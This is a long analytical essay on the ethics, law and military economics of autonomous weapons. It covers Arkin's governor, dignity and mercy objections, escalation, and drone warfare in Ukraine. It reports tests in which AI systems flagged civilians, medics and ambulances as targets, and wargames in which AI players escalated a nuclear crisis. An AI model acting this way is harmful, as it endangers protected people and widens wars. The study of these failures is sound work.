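The Army paid for the work, but it is unclear whether anyone there planned to use it. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers finish such a project, hand it in, and "get little or no feedback."

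### Sharkey's objections

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, thinks the governor leaves out the hard part, which is establishing the facts. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he points out that it has no sensors of its own, so other systems would have to supply them. In the cemetery test, the simulation had already identified the people at the funeral as enemy fighters, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. The tests therefore show that software can apply a rule to known facts, which is useful but fairly unsurprising.

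Sharkey argues that robots lack three things they would need to identify people lawfully. Their sensors can detect a person but can't reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, especially when fighters wear ordinary clothes. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they can code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Robots also lack the common sense to interpret a situation. For example, the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, can check whether a signal is friendly but can't tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

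Surrender and injury are especially difficult to judge because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A fighter who drops his rifle may be giving up or reaching for a grenade. One who lies still could be dead, badly wounded or waiting in ambush. The law protects a fighter once he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight, provided he attempts nothing hostile.

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that cause the least harm, which software already helps with. For a target near a school with 200 children, it might find an attack that kills 50 instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, because there is no common unit for comparing children's lives with military advantage. The governor's search for a release point addresses the easy problem, but its table assumes an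 answer to the hard one.

The US military does use a number of this kind, the "Non-combatant Casualty Value". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for the targeting choices of language models, uses it to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. Researchers can use such a threshold to score a machine's choices consistently, but that doesn't show that the threshold is right, and another country's military could pick a different one.

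Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) concluded that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards." By 2014, Arkin and Sharkey agreed more about the facts than their reputations suggest. At a Red Cross expert meeting in Geneva that year, Arkin said robots could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Sharkey said nobody could guarantee lawful behavior for the foreseeable future. They still disagreed about whether to ban the weapons or keep working on them.

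### A mistake with good information

Ramos gave the mistaken order in August 2009, when he was a platoon leader in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. His platoon was twenty hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their high-power scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted his men and let them fire. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

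Arkin could reasonably cite this as an example of scenario fulfillment. Tired people who expected an attack received several reports that matched that expectation. A computer doesn't get tired, and if it had tracked the position of every friendly soldier, it might have detected that Rangers were in the line of fire.

But a machine with only the same intercepts and reports would probably have fired too, since they all supported the same conclusion. The incident shows that an experienced person with good information can still shoot the wrong people, but not that a machine would have chosen better. If anything, it supports giving the commander a warning system, which would still leave the decision to a human. Because it was an accident among friendly troops, it also bears more on accuracy than on obedience to the law.

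The example is awkward for Ramos's conclusion that machines can't replace human judgment in close combat, because human judgment failed in that case. His better argument is that soldiers in a damaged street have to work out what people mean to do, and "AI computes; it does not judge." He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter.

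### A figure crouching by a road

Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by the roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. These may look almost the same on camera. A soldier who has patrolled the road for a month might know that children play there after school, or notice that everyone else has left the street. Sharkey and Ramos think this kind of context is decisive and that a robot lacks it.

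Arkin's robot would not fire by default. His governor requires a certainty score for each possible target and blocks the shot if the score is below a threshold set before the mission. Similarly, under the 1977 protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The robot could also gather more evidence in ways a frightened soldier might not dare to, such as driving closer, calling out through a loudspeaker, or looking for wires and disturbed soil.

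A high threshold is hard to reach when attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of every 1,000 people who crouch by this road are planting bombs, and that the software flags 90 percent of the bombers and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 4.5 bombers and 50 innocent people, so roughly eleven of every twelve people it flagged would be innocent. For nine of ten flagged people to be bombers, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 innocent people. The same arithmetic applies to any observer, including a soldier.

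Waiting can also do harm. If the figure is planting a bomb and the robot holds its fire, the bomb may hit a later truck with people in it. The robot could stay to watch and stop the traffic while an engineer team checks the spot, but this works much better on a quiet road than during an ambush. If the figure is hurt, somebody should help, and a soldier has options for doing so that an armed robot lacks. Arkin's approach therefore works best where delay does little harm, and Ramos's objection is strongest where someone must decide at once and the robot can't see the clue that matters.

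### Can't yet, or can't ever?

Better software could overcome some of these objections. Sharkey's point about definitions has already lost some force, because engineers now train recognition software on labeled examples instead of writing down what a fighter looks like. General AI models can also describe an unfamiliar scene and suggest what the people in it are doing, so it is hard to argue that software can't use context at all. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", but added that he couldn't rule out a surprise.

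Other limits don't depend on the software. Two people who look identical may have different legal status because of what one of them did ten minutes earlier, which a machine can't learn by analysing their current image. This limits soldiers too, although they may have seen what happened. There will also be no scale for proportionality unless states agree on one. Without one, a machine could learn to imitate experienced commanders, but nobody could prove that its answers, or theirs, were correct. Whether even a correct answer would respect the dignity of the person killed is a separate moral question.

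The evidence on current performance is patchy, but it mostly supports the critics. Older results come from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and other imagery. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the program's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The two Maven figures probably come from different tasks, so they don't show that Maven got worse. Both measure how accurately it identified objects, which is easier than judging whether a person is a lawful target.

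Newer AI systems still make basic legal mistakes. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) describes a test by the American company Vals AI in which leading systems flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. A comparison of 14 systems used an AI-generated image. One prompt described a realistic scene with wounded people and medics, while another said the image came from a computer game. Medics and ambulances should be among the easier cases, because international law gives them distinctive emblems. The systems may have recognized them and flagged them anyway, in which case better image recognition wouldn't help. A test with an artificial image can't establish the error rate in real combat, and a drone's onboard software may work quite differently.

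Arkin's argument assumes a military that wants a governor and sets it strictly, but making a weapon autonomous does not ensure either. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the account to the New York Times. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. The deaths need not have resulted from a recognition error, because software built to find vehicles or buildings can work as designed and still kill civilians if its designers gave it no way to tell military ones from civilian ones.

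Deception is harder to assess. Dummy targets are now a practical countermeasure to consider in Ukraine, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses what they can do against AI guidance. A drone that attacks a plywood tank in a field is wasted but harms no one. Civilians face more danger when fighters disguise military trucks as farm trucks. Engineers or commanders may respond by making the software readier to attack farm trucks, and human gunners may also be tempted to fire on them more readily.

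Any system that learned from examples can have trouble when conditions change. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that unrepresentative training data can lead a system to misidentify targets systematically, and that no testing program can predict every outcome against an adaptable enemy. Software trained mainly on summer footage might do badly in snow, or in a district where farmers wear surplus camouflage. A flaw in shared software can appear in every drone that runs it, and so affect far more than the single patrol affected by one soldier's misjudgment.

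### What a fair comparison would measure

Arkin's claim is about error rates, so testing it would require soldiers and machines to face the same scenes, with the same information, time limits and rules of engagement. The scenes should include many more civilians than attackers, some wounded and surrendering fighters, and disguises and weather that the software's developers had not seen. A machine that never fired would never wrongly shoot a civilian, so researchers would need to count failures to stop real attackers as well as wrongful shots.

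The test should also include soldiers advised by software. An army can choose that arrangement, and it might work better than soldiers or machines alone, unless the soldiers simply accept the software's mistakes. Even a good experiment would tend to overstate how well both soldiers and machines perform in combat, because the soldiers would be rested and not under fire, and the machines would have clean images and familiar sensors. For proportionality, researchers could measure only how closely the answers matched those of experienced commanders.

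The test would need many trials. If trained soldiers wrongly fired in one of every 1,000 encounters, testers would have to run a machine through about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful shot to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was lower. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

No public study appears to have compared how well machines and soldiers obey the laws of war. The Maven tests come closest, but they compared people and software only at recognizing objects. Arkin and colleagues planned experiments on whether their software's briefings made operators follow the laws of war more closely. In the feasibility test they reported, the only user was one of the experimenters, pretending to be a novice.

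## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it errs less?

Even if those trials showed that an armed robot wrongly shot fewer civilians than trained soldiers did, some people would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, separated the question of whether machines can select targets properly from the question of whether they should. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, though he accepts that it might lead to deaths that better targeting would have prevented.

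### Dignity

Heyns thinks each person has a right to respect as an irreplaceable individual, and that soldiers keep this right even when the law allows the enemy to kill them. Somebody therefore has to consider whether killing is necessary in each case. Software that matches a sensor reading to a stored pattern can't do that, because it doesn't understand what a life is or what it means to end one. Heyns warned in 2013 that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

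He compares the programmer of such a weapon to a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory for a crime. Both decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria will die, and nobody then considers the particular person. The analogy is imperfect because a judge asks what a defendant did, whereas the law of war generally lets soldiers attack people simply because they belong to the enemy's forces.

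The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the law. As Heyns summarizes it, Asaro argues that the law of war implicitly requires lethal force to follow from a deliberate human decision. On this view, people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they can't delegate that authority to a machine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is concerned with the link between what a person intends and what the weapon does. As its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains, someone who fires a remote-controlled weapon chooses a specific armored vehicle at a specific place and time, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon supplies a target description, an area and a time period without knowing which vehicle it will attack.

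One reply is that artillery shells and mines don't understand anything either. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist in Australia, writes in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) that nobody has convincingly explained how autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that other weapons don't. The reply is only partly right about artillery. A gun crew may know nothing about the people under its shells, but someone chose where and when to fire and could have had a reason.

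Mines are a closer parallel, because nobody decides who will trigger one. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), a French researcher calls the antipersonnel mine an autonomous weapon. Most states have banned antipersonnel mines, but the ban gives Heyns little support because its main motive was the carnage among civilians. The ICRC acknowledges that earlier debates about restricting weapons focused on effects rather than on how anyone decided to attack. Antitank mines remain lawful, although nobody chooses their victims. Asaro's argument implies that using them is wrong too, and he should probably accept that.

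A second reply is that victims are no better off when a person, rather than a machine, chooses to kill them. Heyns answers that the way a life ends affects its meaning, and that the law forbids some methods of execution even where it allows the death penalty. But he concedes in a footnote that a rocket kills in the same way whoever or whatever launched it. His argument is therefore better understood as being about how the attacker treats the victim than about what the victim experiences.

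Baker raises the practical difficulty that armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomy, so outsiders often won't know which mode killed someone. He accepts that a secret violation is still a violation, as when a peeping Tom is never caught, but considers this a poor basis for rules of war. He also mentions the complaint that dignity is a distinctly Western and individualistic concept. Heyns's article answers this complaint well by showing that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly states a right to dignity, while the European Convention on Human Rights does not.

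Heyns is more persuasive about mercy. Before a soldier kills, the attack must be lawful and the soldier must also think it warranted. In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber. He could lawfully have shot it down, but he escorted it to safety. A machine set to use all the force the law allows would have fired. Commanders could set stricter limits than the law requires, and a machine would never kill out of revenge, so it is unclear whether soldiers or machines would spare more people. Still, programmers can include only the kinds of mercy they think of beforehand.

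Campaigners disagree about how much to rely on the dignity argument. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting it ahead of arguments about accuracy, because better software can't resolve the dignity objection and because arguments about civilian deaths imply that machines may freely kill soldiers. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who reviewed criticisms of the dignity argument, advises against relying on it alone.

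Heyns compares the rule that people must stay in charge to the ban on torture, which human rights lawyers defend even where torture might save lives. The hardest problem for his view is that if the machine made fewer mistakes, the rule would mean more civilian deaths. Those civilians have dignity too, and many of them would presumably choose the more accurate weapon.

### Protecting one's own soldiers

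The best-known moral argument for removing people from combat comes from the American philosopher Bradley Strawser, who defended remotely piloted drones in 2010. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), by the philosopher Erich Riesen, discusses his "principle of unnecessary risk". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A commander orders a soldier to do something justified, in a just war.
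2. Other things being equal, the commander should not expose the soldier to a risk of death unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
3. For some missions, a drone can replace a crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability.
4. For those missions, the military has a duty to use the drone.

This argument is strong, and it also applies to much older equipment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser describing drones as a continuation of a long effort to move warriors farther from their enemies. An army would need to justify sending a driver down a mined road when a robot could carry the load.

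None of the four steps concerns who decides to fire. A drone pilot in Nevada is already out of the enemy's reach, so letting software decide when to fire doesn't make the pilot safer. The ICRC makes the same point, with a possible exception for defense against missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond.

The war in Ukraine suggests another exception. Pilots of small drones have to stay within a few miles of the front, where the enemy hunts for them, and a drone that needed no radio link could let them work farther back. But pilots could get some of the same protection by approving the target and leaving the last stretch of the flight to terminal guidance. The principle supports removing the human decision only where making that decision keeps someone in danger.

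Strawser doesn't draw the further conclusion himself. He wrote that other moral objections to autonomous weapons outweigh his principle. He also said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that a morally responsible human agent has to be involved.

Riesen thinks Strawser's principle should also cover psychological harm and "moral risk", the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. He argues that if an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war as well as a human-controlled one does on average, fewer young soldiers would have to make decisions that haunt them, and blame for its mistakes would fall on more people, including designers, testers and regulators.

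Riesen illustrates this with a house that contains three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to bomb it, or a panel of eleven people votes. He prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because he thinks guilt gets disproportionately worse as it concentrates in one person. For example, if the badness of guilt grew with the square of each person's share, splitting the guilt equally among eleven people would reduce the total badness to one eleventh.

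The example doesn't really support autonomy. All eleven panelists consider this particular house and these civilians. The engineers who wrote a weapon's software years earlier could not have done that. An army could also adopt the panel and still require human approval. Riesen is right that sharing blame can't make a machine careless, but it might lead the company that tests the machine, or the officer who launches it, to be careless.

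Riesen and Heyns disagree more deeply about whether the burden of killing is a harm to reduce. Heyns thinks somebody should feel that burden, even when the killing is lawful, partly because people who have felt it have passed on a reluctance to fight. Riesen's concern for soldiers is reasonable, and drone crews do suffer from what they see and do. But better care, shorter tours and shared decisions would reduce that suffering while leaving the decision to kill with people.

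### Killing without risk

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, worries that soldiers can be too safe. Before publishing *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* in 2002, he wrote about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which lasted 78 days without NATO losing anyone in combat.

Kahn starts from the fact that most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. Many are conscripts who may not support the war. He argues that they may still kill each other because each side puts the other at risk, so both act in a kind of self-defense. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) quotes his view that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill." If one side faces no risk, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves. Their work becomes more like policing, and police may not shoot people simply for being enemy soldiers. The paradox is that a state has good reason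 to protect its soldiers, but if it succeeds completely, it undermines their license to kill.

The usual reply is that the license to kill enemy soldiers depends on the threat they pose, which needn't be to the person who fires. A gunner shelling a town endangers its residents even if the drone pilot who attacks him is a thousand miles away. Baker remarks that ethics doesn't seem to require combatants to "fight stupid". Armies attacked from safety long before drones, with submarines and with artillery that outranged the enemy's.

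The reply also has a weakness, because posing a threat is not enough to make someone a legitimate target. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* gives the example of a villain who attacks someone for no good reason. When the victim fights back, he threatens the villain, but the villain doesn't gain a right to kill him in self-defense. This casts doubt on the idea that both sides in a war have an equal license to kill, but it doesn't help Kahn much. The victim may defend himself from behind a locked door, so a country fighting a just war can apparently do so safely too.

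Kahn's argument is stronger in very one-sided campaigns, where enemy conscripts may threaten hardly anyone. Even there, having a distant operator approve each shot doesn't restore mutual risk. Approval would help only if the operator also had to establish that the particular person was dangerous or guilty, as in policing.

Removing risk from soldiers may also shift it onto civilians. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the crucial moral question is whether autonomous weapons redistribute risk fairly, and argue that some would. This seems a better test than Kahn's. Making soldiers safe is not unjust to civilians who are no worse off, but it is unjust if an army protects its own people by accepting more mistakes that harm other people.

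### Easier wars

Governments may also fight more readily when machines take the losses. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that remote weapons are especially attractive to democratic leaders whose citizens don't want to die, or lose their children, for aims that may not be worth it. Voters may refuse to lose a thousand soldiers for a small gain but may barely notice the loss of a thousand robots, even though people on the other side, who have no vote, die in both cases.

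Riesen answers that this objection applies to anything that makes fighting safer, including body armor and remotely piloted drones, and that the extent to which safer wars lead to more wars is an empirical question. *Striking Power* adds that countries with advanced weapons will see no merit in risking more of their troops. A lower threshold for war could also do some good, since the same machines would make it easier to defend an ally or stop a massacre.

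These replies show that the objection isn't specific to autonomy, but autonomy could make the problem worse. Remotely piloted drones need trained crews, so the supply of crews limits how large the force can become. A government whose weapons chose their own targets could fight a bigger war without calling up many more people.

Replacing people with machines may not rid war of human losses. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke asks whether war will continue to demand human sacrifice. An enemy that can't hurt a country by destroying its robots has a reason to attack people instead, such as the technicians who maintain the robots or the residents of the country's cities. If leaders expect this, they may remain cautious about going to war.

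Public opinion could restrain leaders too. According to the ICRC, polls up to 2018 suggested general opposition to autonomous weapons and a stronger reaction to them than to remote-controlled ones. But people who oppose a weapon in a survey may accept it once it is saving their own soldiers, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion in future wars.

### Escalation at machine speed

Machines might also turn a crisis into a war that nobody wanted. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which fighting escalates faster than leaders can react. For example, a patrol boat's software might misclassify a maneuver as an attack and fire. The other side's weapons return fire within seconds, and nearby systems on both sides respond as if a battle had begun. Sailors could die before any minister is told, and their deaths would add pressure to retaliate.

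Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey warned in Asia Times in 2026 that a simple sensor or computer error could start such a chain. They add that leaders with a false impression of what their systems can do may become overconfident or attack first.

The American research organization RAND explored these dangers in a wargame, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players managed a conventional conflict with crewed and uncrewed systems and could choose how autonomously their systems operated. Some changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

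The most interesting result is that players can use the autonomy setting as a signal. A player who lets the weapons fire by themselves gives up some power to hold back, which makes the threat more believable but also makes an accident more likely. A rule requiring human approval would remove this option, so some commanders might dislike the rule.

The game was exploratory, so it shows that unintended escalation is plausible but not how often it would happen. People also misread each other and escalate when no software is involved. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times, requiring human approval in only some of the runs. RAND also warned that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals to calm down, but this was a prediction. The game also predates today's AI systems, which can interpret a diplomatic message far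 better than those of 2020.

More recent games have used AI players. League and Dawson (2026) describe one in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in which AI players managed a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate. That matters for governments that might ask AI for advice in a crisis, but it has little bearing on weapons, because a drone that picks out vehicles makes no decisions about national strategy.

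### Which arguments require human approval?

These arguments call for quite different things from people, and two of them count just as much against a drone with a pilot.

| Argument | What people would have to do | Does it also count against remote control? |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro: people can't delegate the authority to kill | Make a considered decision about each use of lethal force | No, if the operator has time to think |
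| Heyns: dignity requires deliberation | Judge the particular attack, though not necessarily every shot | No |
| ICRC: intent must connect to outcome | Choose the target, or set tight limits on target, place and time | No |
| Mercy | See the target and be able to hold fire | Not where the operator has a clear view |
| Strawser: someone must be morally responsible | Take responsibility for the attack | No |
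| Kahn: killing requires mutual risk | Share the danger, or establish that each target is individually liable | Yes |
| Easier wars | Restrain governments before they start fighting | Yes |
| Escalation | Keep enough time and control to interrupt an exchange of fire | Only slightly, since operators slow the exchange |

Only Asaro's argument clearly requires a person to approve each engagement, though the argument from mercy comes close to requiring it. Heyns is less strict than his language suggests. He imagines a weapon that enters a building to find one enemy commander, whom a person has already identified, and strikes soon afterward. He thinks people could have meaningful control over that attack, even though the machine would take the last step alone.

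The Russian drone attack at the Zaporizhzhia gas station shows why it matters which decisions humans make. According to Schwarz and Dorsey, the drone's operators programmed it to fly toward the station, and its software then chose the exact point to hit, probably propane tanks. If the station had no military use, the main wrong was a person's decision to send the drone there. Requiring a person to approve the final aim point would not have prevented the attack if that person wanted to hit the station.

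Several writers would relax the requirement for weapons that attack objects. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy in some defensive weapons of this kind, but not in lethal ones or in those that could seriously endanger peace. This exception works well for a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea, but it is less clear how it applies when the target is an armored vehicle, an object with a crew inside.

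## How does the search for an advantage shape the design?

Militaries choose weapons to beat opponents who are doing the same, and this competition affects how much a person gets to decide. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey argues that approving every attack requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. In his view, the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming cuts the links, fast weapons shorten the time to decide, and drones are cheap enough to arrive in numbers that exhaust the operators.

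### Cheap attackers and expensive defenders

The cost exchange compares what one side spends to destroy something with what the other side loses. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimated Russia's spending from Ukrainian air force reports for September 2022 to December 2024. About 90 percent of Russia's Shahed attack drones failed to reach a target. The researchers assumed a price of $35,000 each, although published estimates ranged from $20,000 to $80,000. This gives

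cost per target struck = price per drone ÷ share that hit = $35,000 ÷ 0.10 = $350,000.

Russia's most cost-effective missile, probably the Kh-22, cost about $1 million per target struck. It carries about 2,200 pounds of payload and the Shahed carries 110, so the missile was cheaper per pound delivered, at roughly $450 compared with $3,200. The Shahed is the better buy only when a small warhead is enough, as it is for a transformer or a parked aircraft.

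On the defending side, a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million and an AIM-9X slightly over $1 million. Either costs many times as much as a Shahed, but firing a million-dollar missile can still be sensible if it saves a $20 million substation. So comparing prices isn't enough to decide whether to take a particular shot. The comparison is more useful for working out which side will run out first. CSIS put American production at 137 AIM-9X and 48 Patriot missiles a month. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones. Even if Ukraine had received a full month's production of both missiles and every one had hit, it could have stopped only about one drone in 29.

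Ukraine therefore also uses machine guns, false satellite navigation signals and small interceptor drones. Makers of interceptor drones now undercut each other by thousands of dollars instead of millions (Livingstone, 2026, *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*). Russia's drones have also adapted, tripling their success rate by flying higher and in larger waves, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT*. If the rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, for example, the cost per target would fall from $350,000 to about $117,000. Russia's newer Geran-4 has a jet engine and uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors (Altman, 2026, *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*).

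Keeping a small drone cheap can also limit human control. A satellite link and a good camera would let the pilot study the target for longer, but together they can cost more than the rest of the drone.

### More machines than pilots

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Each first-person-view drone attack needs a small team, so Ukraine can run short of trained crews before it runs short of drones. It can respond by training more people or by making each flight more likely to succeed.

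Terminal guidance does both. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It gives a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 percent for those that steer themselves to the target. The average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. The last column uses a price of $500 for every drone.

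| Guidance | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot only, low estimate | 10% | 10 | $5,000 |
| Pilot only, high estimate | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
| Terminal guidance, low estimate | 70% | 1.4 | $714 |
| Terminal guidance, high estimate | 80% | 1.25 | $625 |

CSIS also found that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, which fits the hit rates well. At the midpoint hit rate of 15 percent, eight ordinary drones have a 73 percent chance of at least one hit and nine have a 77 percent chance, about the same as a single guided drone.

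At the midpoints, a guided drone could cost up to five times as much as an ordinary one, or $2,500 instead of $500, and still cost no more per hit. Buyers may pay far less. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance that costs about $500 and reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometers away.

The saving in crew time is just as large. If each flight takes half an hour, a crew needs 200 minutes per hit without guidance and 40 minutes with it. The saving could be larger still if one person were able to supervise several drones at once.

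These hit rates are probably overstated. Some interviewees make or buy the guidance software, and Ukrainian forces may count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. But even at a true hit rate of 35 percent, guided drones would need fewer than three attempts per hit on average.

CSIS adds that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas piloting once required extensive flight hours. This makes many more people available as operators. However, the features only shorten training in flying, and operators cannot learn in half an hour to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier under a camouflage net.

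Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted guided drones to make up at least half of its 2025 purchases, or about a million drones. Ukraine had not published such a target.

### Seconds to fire

The time before impact is distance divided by speed. A missile that flies at 300 meters per second and first appears on radar 25 kilometers away arrives in about 83 seconds. A drone that flies at 50 meters per second and is visible from 1 kilometer away arrives in 20 seconds.

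Someone has to approve the shot well before impact. Suppose a ship wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometers away, using an interceptor that averages 600 meters per second. The missile reaches that distance after 67 seconds and the interceptor takes about 8, so the crew has about 58 seconds to decide. That is enough time to check the radar track quickly and perhaps make one radio call. If the missile skims the waves and the radar first detects it at 10 kilometers, the crew has about 8 seconds.

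If a gun can open fire at 800 meters, the range the Bullfrog's maker claims, and must stop a drone by 200 meters, it has 12 seconds to act against a drone flying at 50 meters per second. If it needs 3 seconds to aim and fire at each target, it can stop four drones that arrive together. If it also waits 3 seconds for an operator to approve each target, it can stop only two. Against drones twice as fast, it could stop two without approval and one with it.

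A better control screen could recover much of the loss by letting the operator approve firing at the next drone while the gun fires at the current one. The crew could also switch on an automatic mode in advance, for a limited time and a limited part of the sky. They would need to choose the limits carefully, because speed alone doesn't distinguish a missile from an airliner, which cruises at about 250 meters per second.

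Speed is a much weaker reason to automate attacks. A drone approaching a parked truck can usually circle for another minute while somebody takes a second look. The truck may be about to leave, but the delay rarely endangers the attacker's own people.

### Ways around jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use, so that neither can pick out the other's signal. Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a zone about 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming in this zone routinely cuts the pilot's link to the drone. Pilots try to switch frequencies and use brief gaps in the jamming, as a Ukrainian drone trainer discusses in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025). Engineers have four main ways to deal with jamming.

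| Response | Range | Price | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | As far as the radio link allows, plus the last 1 or 2 km | Now available in drones costing about $500 | Chooses the target, but may be unable to stop the final dive |
| Fiber-optic cable | As long as the cable, often 10 to 20 km | A spool, whose weight also reduces the explosive charge | Everything, with live video until impact |
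| Relay drone | Well beyond the pilot's own radio horizon | A second aircraft and often more crew | Everything, until jamming or gunfire removes the relay |
| Full autonomy | As far as the battery or fuel lasts | A computer costing a few hundred dollars | The area, the time and the types of target, before launch |

With terminal guidance, locking on to a target from farther away gives a drone better protection from jamming, but it also leaves more time for a civilian car to pull up beside the target after the person's last decision. CSIS reports that lock-on distances have grown from about 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and up to 2 kilometers in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers those distances in about 11, 36 and 72 seconds.

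A fiber-optic cable carries the video and commands as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect it, and the pilot can turn the drone away at the last moment. But the cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range and agility. StrategyPage's *Winning* reports that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones use such cables. Carey treats fiber-optic drones as an exception to his claim that requiring approval for each attack is "effectively dead". If those figures are roughly right, the exception covers a quarter to a third of the drones in the war he cites.

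Relays suit longer flights. Larger "mothership" drones can carry small attack drones toward the target and relay their signals, and Gosselin-Malo reports that they are increasingly common. Since late 2025, Ukraine has attacked Russian supply lines with strike drones that have ranges of 30 to 200 kilometers, for which cables are impractical. These drones find their targets semi-autonomously, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, credits them with starting to shift the initiative to Ukraine.

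A fully autonomous drone resists jamming, and it is also harder to detect if it transmits nothing. But then nobody sees what it hit. Two cases from this war show how much that matters when investigators try to establish what happened.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the magazine New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described ten quadcopters that flew 3 to 5 kilometers toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes they switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*.

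The drones sent back no video. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that piloted drones later went to the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

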